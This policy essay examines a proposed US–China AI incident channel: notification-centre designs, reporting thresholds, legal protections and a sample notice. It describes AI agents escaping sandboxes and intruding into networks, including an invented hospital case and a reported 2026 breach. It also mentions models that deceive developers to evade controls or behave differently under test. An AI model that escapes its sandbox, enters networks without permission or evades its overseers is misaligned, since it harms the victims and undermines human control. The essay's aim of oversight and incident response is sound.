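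Most of the details needed to turn the September sentence into a working channel are not public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that officials have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

| Detail | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | Whether near misses, stolen models and criminal misuse count |
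| Notification threshold | Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents | How serious, and who decides |
| Staff | He and Bessent lead the dialogue | Who answers the channel, at what hours, and with what technical training |
| Reply time | Bessent spoke of prompt warnings | Any deadline for a first warning or for a reply |
| Protection of messages | Nothing | Whether the receiver may publish a report or use it in sanctions, lawsuits or export decisions |

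The governments may have settled some of this in private. Secrecy about telephone numbers and staff would be normal, and each side could learn from a published threshold how much it can hide. But developers need to know the definition and how messages are protected. An American company that finds one of its agents in a Chinese network can't judge whether to tell its government without knowing what the government will pass on and what Beijing may do with the report.

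Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is likely to take up much of their time. The truce expires a few weeks later, and the two governments have not set a date for reducing tariffs on the US$30 billion of goods that each agreed to treat more favourably. On 25 November, Guo responded to reports that Washington planned new tariffs on China and other trading partners, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). The September announcements set no AI task for the G20 meeting. The presidents could use the meeting to open the channel or to put Bessent's military understanding in writing, but they could equally not mention the channel.

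### How far the agreement can go

Observers disagree about whether the agreement will lead to something larger. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was hopeful in September. He thought the attention to working-level contact and crisis management suggested that the two governments wanted stability to depend on more than their leaders' friendship. Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction". Abiri goes furthest, arguing that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

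Zhu Feng, who heads the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, expects much less. He called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but said it would not change the American decision to compete with China and warned against "excessive illusions" about summits. Kyle Chan's expectations fall between the two. He told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks on AI, but Chan does not expect a grand bargain or an arms control treaty. If Chan is right about Trump's reasons, the talks could become harder to defend in Washington as Chinese models catch up. American officials would also have more Chinese accidents to ask about by then.

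The events of November support Zhu's view of the rivalry, since Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the friendliest meeting of the year. They don't refute Wang's view, because the working-level contact he valued continued after the rules were tightened. But the officials who met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November discussed farm products, for which both governments already had inspectors, regulations and goods to sell.

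## Designs for an AI incident channel and the objections to them

A US–China channel for AI incidents would need its own version of those inspectors and regulations, with staff who can judge a developer's report and rules that make developers send one. Researchers were proposing such a channel well before the two governments agreed to it. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published about three weeks after the Geneva talks of May 2024, Ruhl (2024) suggested copying the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each government would tell the other about AI accidents, and might also give notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Most later proposals would have governments disclose less, and they differ on whether to write the rules before or after the first message.

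### Selective sharing and the notification centre

At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan proposed starting without rules and sharing information selectively, case by case, some of which could already be public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes him as wanting to start with a "piecemeal solution and build this as we go along".

Officials might first discuss the published reports on the Hugging Face attack, which they could do without revealing any secrets. One government could then send a private note about a small case of its own, and send another if the first didn't leak. After a dozen cases, the officials would know which facts each side always asks for and could make sharing those facts a rule. Kimmel proposes a similar path for a working group, from information sharing that requires little of either side to substantive technical and political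 cooperation.

Incidents in third countries would be good practice for using the channel, because the sender has less to be embarrassed about. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the system discussed before the September summit could include warnings of rogue AI anywhere in the world. Ruhl imagined China learning that a laboratory in another country had trained a model that was gathering resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to infrastructure. Beijing could call Washington about that without admitting to any failure of its own.

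Chan wants officials to run the exchange, because the Chinese side needs a "green light from the top". But that approval would only let the talks begin. Under selective sharing, somebody senior would still have to approve each message, which may take too long in an emergency.

A notification centre modelled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would settle that question beforehand, with agreed forms that a duty officer could send at any hour. Al-Sayed thinks short, fixed forms could force governments to work through technical and organisational questions early. For instance, to complete a form about an escaped agent, officials in A must already know whom to call at each developer at night. The AI version would also need a form for questions, since the victim often notices an intrusion before the developer does.

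IAPS proposes a standing dialogue with subgroups that would include technical officials and industry representatives. It cites the US–China maritime consultations as evidence that the two countries can sustain regular, narrow talks that are useful to both. The consultations are a mixed precedent because they were interrupted from 2022 to 2024.

### The hospital case, hour by hour

The times below are invented and count from the moment the agent enters the hospital's network in B. Both columns assume that B's investigators are competent and that the developer reports as soon as it knows.

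| Hour | Selective sharing | Notification centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The records fail and the hospital turns ambulances away | The same |
| 8 | B traces the traffic to servers in A and emails an official it knows there, who is asleep | B's duty officer sends a question form with the server addresses and times |
| 8½ | No reply | A's duty officer acknowledges the form and alerts the testing body, which contacts developers' night engineers |
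| 11 | No reply | A developer recognises the addresses, stops the agent and reports it |
| 12 | No reply | A's duty officer sends a first notice, and B's centre forwards it to the hospital's technicians |
| 14 | The official in A reads the email and asks the testing body to contact developers | The technicians remove two accounts that the agent had created |
| 18 | The developer finds the agent, stops it and reports it | The developer prepares its logs |
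| 24 | Trade, intelligence and foreign ministry officials in A are still editing the reply | B receives extracts from the logs |
| 30 | A telephones B to say that it was an accident | B's investigators compare the extracts with the hospital's records |
| 48 | B receives extracts from the logs | The investigators send their remaining questions |

B hears from A 18 hours sooner under the centre than under selective sharing. Seven of those hours come from finding the agent earlier, because a staffed desk passes on B's question overnight. The other eleven come from faster approval, because officials in A take one hour to clear the message instead of twelve.

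The centre's advantage depends on the form and the night desk. The two governments could adopt both and still choose which incidents to report, as Chan suggests. The small number of cyber notices between Washington and Moscow suggests that staff at a purely voluntary desk may have little to do, but regular test messages would at least keep them in practice.

Both designs fail if neither the victim nor the developer has noticed the intrusion. In both columns, the search began because B asked a question at hour eight. Australia never asked such a question about Medicare because it did not know anyone had broken in.

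### What would trigger a message

Unlike Chan, Paul Triolo would start with domestic reporting rules, followed by a shared threshold and dedicated technical staff. He told VOA that the staff could sit in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. This order makes sense for a permanent system, but American legislation could take years, and the channel would go unused in the meantime.

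Triolo and Chan also expect different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The hospital case meets both thresholds, but the Medicare breach meets only Triolo's.

His threshold would produce far more messages. OpenAI alone had notified over 100 organisations about its agents' activity by October 2026. Frequent minor notices would give duty officers practice and make a serious notice less startling, but a busy official might miss the serious one. Having a routine form for unauthorised access and an urgent one for harm would help.

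Researchers in both countries have suggested agreeing on such grades. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the September dialogue establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao supports starting with a hierarchy of risks, an idea she credits to Melanie Sisson.

### A military hotline and red lines

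In September 2026 Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published proposals for military systems in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang proposes a hotline for incidents in which countries' AI systems react to each other. For example, one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. According to The Straits Times, a government could use the hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

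Those labels would suit a civilian channel too. A duty officer who can choose "still under investigation" doesn't have to make a guess that they may have to retract later.

Sisson and Jiang would also limit what AI may do. Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines to prevent AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

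The wording of such a rule would affect how honestly governments report accidents. Sisson's rule concerns who starts an attack, so if nobody in A gave an order, A can report the accident without admitting that it broke a promise. If the governments turned Jiang's protection for healthcare into a ban on all AI intrusions into hospitals, the accident itself would be a violation, and A would have more reason to hide it. The governments could avoid this by stating that an accident reported promptly is not a violation.

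Nuclear systems are a special case because leaders may have very little time to respond. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 US nuclear review suggests Washington might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack with strategic effects, which may include a cyberattack. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both countries' leaders quickly. A notification centre would therefore need rules for deciding which incidents a president must hear about immediately and which can wait.

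Ruhl cites accounts that the existing defence telephone link carried an important reassurance in 2020. After American officials learned that China's army feared an attack, General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. That fear had built up slowly enough for a telephone call to address it, but Jiang's two machines could finish their exchange before anyone dialled.

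### What developers must already report

No US federal law requires the reports that Triolo's sequence depends on, but two states and the European Union have begun to require them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the most advanced models, and the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
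| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What developers report | Loss of control or stolen weights that cause death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Largely the same | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and some other harms |
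| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed a voluntary code |
| Passing it abroad | The law lists state bodies and the federal government as onward recipients | The law sets up no route to a foreign government | Allowed to regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |

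The hospital case shows gaps in all three. California's rule on loss of control would not apply if every diverted ambulance reached another hospital in time, because nobody would have died or been injured. Its rule on deceptive models might apply, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

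Under the European rules, the developer could argue that restoring the records from a backup makes the disruption reversible. It could also argue that the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. The OpenAI agent that escaped in the 2026 Medicare breach was an internal research model, so the exemption could cover systems like it.

California's emergency office may send an incident report to the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and national security. No statute sets out how the report would then reach Beijing or Canberra. The EU has the clearest legal path for sharing reports abroad, but no confidentiality arrangement on AI between Brussels and Beijing is publicly known.

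Since November 2025, China's internet regulator has required most network operators that suffer a serious cyber incident to report it within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. If B were China, its government would therefore hear from the hospital on the first morning. But the rules do not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its own agent has broken into a foreign network.

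### Protecting the sender

Aviation has dealt with a similar reluctance to report. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, and their company had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme the following year, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

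A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

A similar confidential reporting system for AI would work well for near misses. A report from the OpenAI team that noticed stray agents in May 2026 could have warned other developers weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, without naming the company. The body that collects such reports should not also issue export orders or buy AI models, because developers might not confide in a body with power over them, just as pilots did not confide in their regulator. Anonymity would be less useful to the hospital, which needs to reach the engineers who ran the agent.

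The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers another kind of protection. It shields companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack with the government or one another, exempts what they share from public records requests, and limits how regulators can use it against them. The protection has been unreliable because Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, then revived it only until the following January.

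A 2022 law on attacks against critical infrastructure bars courts from admitting a company's incident report as evidence, but not the records behind it. A company can therefore report early without the report being used against it in court, and people it has harmed can still prove their case from other documents.

Both laws were written mainly for victims. A developer whose agent did the hacking is in a different position, and an American statute can't bind a prosecutor in B. B would have to promise to use a notice only to respond to the incident, to keep it confidential for an agreed period, and not to introduce it in court. Its prosecutors could still investigate with evidence they found themselves. Full immunity would be too generous, since a reckless developer could then escape punishment by sending a notice.

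### A sample message

A's duty officer might send the following at hour twelve. Any official in B may read entries marked "safe to send". "Sensitive" entries go only to the two centres and the people repairing the hospital's network. "Withheld" entries stay in A for now.

| Field | Draft entry | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Type | First notice of an AI incident, in reply to your question; facts incomplete | Safe to send |
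| Status | Believed accidental; still under investigation | Safe to send |
| Time | The agent entered the network about 12 hours ago | Safe to send |
| Current state | The developer stopped the agent an hour ago and is looking for copies | Safe to send |
| Request | Please keep the hospital's server logs so that we can compare them with ours | Safe to send |
| Next message | In 12 hours, even if we have nothing new | Safe to send |
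| Traces | Internet addresses that the agent used, and two accounts that it created | Sensitive |
| Way in | The software flaw that let the agent into the hospital's network | Sensitive |
| Developer | The company's name and a duty engineer's telephone number | Sensitive |
| Evidence, to follow | The task that staff gave the agent, and the log of its steps inside the hospital | Sensitive |
| Other victims | Names of two organisations that the developer has not yet reached | Withheld |
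| Model | Version, test results and safeguards | Withheld |
| Escape | How the agent left its sandbox | Withheld |

The evidence field is the hardest to get right. B can compare the agent's steps with the hospital's logs, but they would match whether or not somebody had ordered the attack. The assigned task is better evidence of intent, but B has nothing to check it against. Developers could help by regularly depositing digital fingerprints of their test instructions with an outside body. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. This would show that the harmless task existed before the intrusion, but it would not rule out that someone had given the agent another task.

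Withholding the escape route could also leave a laboratory in B exposed if its sandbox has the same weakness. The developer could describe the weakness in a later message, after fixing its own sandbox.

### Objections and replies

Al-Sayed objects to copying the nuclear centres mainly because companies hold the facts about AI. So far, reporting laws only partly answer this objection, because the two state laws would leave out many escapes that injure nobody. IAPS would also bring industry into its subgroups.

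She also argues that talks between states obscure failures that developers are responsible for. In the sample message, B's officials learn the company's name but the hospital's patients don't. Governments could set a date for releasing the name, perhaps 90 days after the incident, unless that would expose an unfixed flaw. The delay would give the developer time to help with repairs without letting it stay anonymous permanently.

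Officials could object that the "way in" field gives away capabilities. If an agent found a flaw that no human had noticed, B learns something about the model even without its name. A long series of notices would reveal more, including how well A monitors its developers. Leaving out the model's details reduces what B learns but can't eliminate it. But B learns most of what it knows about the agent's abilities from the attack on the hospital, which it has already seen.

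A government that had ordered the attack could also send the sample message, hoping that B would wait while the agent kept working. B can guard against this by continuing to block the agent whatever A says and letting the notice affect only its decision about retaliation. An attacker who supplied the real addresses would help B end the intrusion, and B would soon find that false ones didn't match its records. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that a departure from agreed conduct can serve as an early warning. These replies work well when the target is a hospital, because B loses little by waiting a day before retaliating. They are much weaker when the target is a nuclear command system, because a false message might need to deceive B for only ten minutes.

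Critics disagree about whether a channel would lead to too little regulation or too much. Al-Sayed fears that governments will set up a channel with each other and leave developers without real oversight. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that talks could drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships in the 1920s, and the Biological Weapons Convention, both of which began with talks.

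Al-Sayed's worry fits recent events better. The Trump administration agreed to the channel while keeping its own rules for developers voluntary, and War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Christopher LaRoche's November article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which The Straits Times quotes, presents a hotline as only a step. One safeguard would be to publish the number of incidents developers reported each year and the number of notices the government sent abroad. If both numbers were zero in a year like 2026, legislators would know that the channel could not substitute for a reporting law.

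James Andrew Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, objects to the comparison with arms control. When asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no." He said that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need.

Most supporters of an incident channel could agree with Lewis. War on the Rocks treats the channel as a confidence-building measure because arms control looks unpromising: cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect, neither country wants to disclose its capabilities, and New START expired in February 2026 with little sign of interest in new treaties. Lewis's objection counts against Jiang's red lines, which would restrict what each country's systems may do, and against Ruhl's suggestion that governments announce training runs. It counts much less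 against a form reporting that an agent has escaped. A few years of such forms would also provide some of the data that Lewis finds missing.

Lewis would rather discuss standards, principles and guidelines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would start with how to test models for extreme risks, and notes that Jack Clark considered the results of Shanghai AI Lab's own tests similar to Anthropic's. Matt Sheehan wants engineers to compare how they test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how they build sandboxes that models can't escape. In the hospital case, a better sandbox would have kept the agent off the network, and A could have given B the design without disclosing anything about the model inside it.
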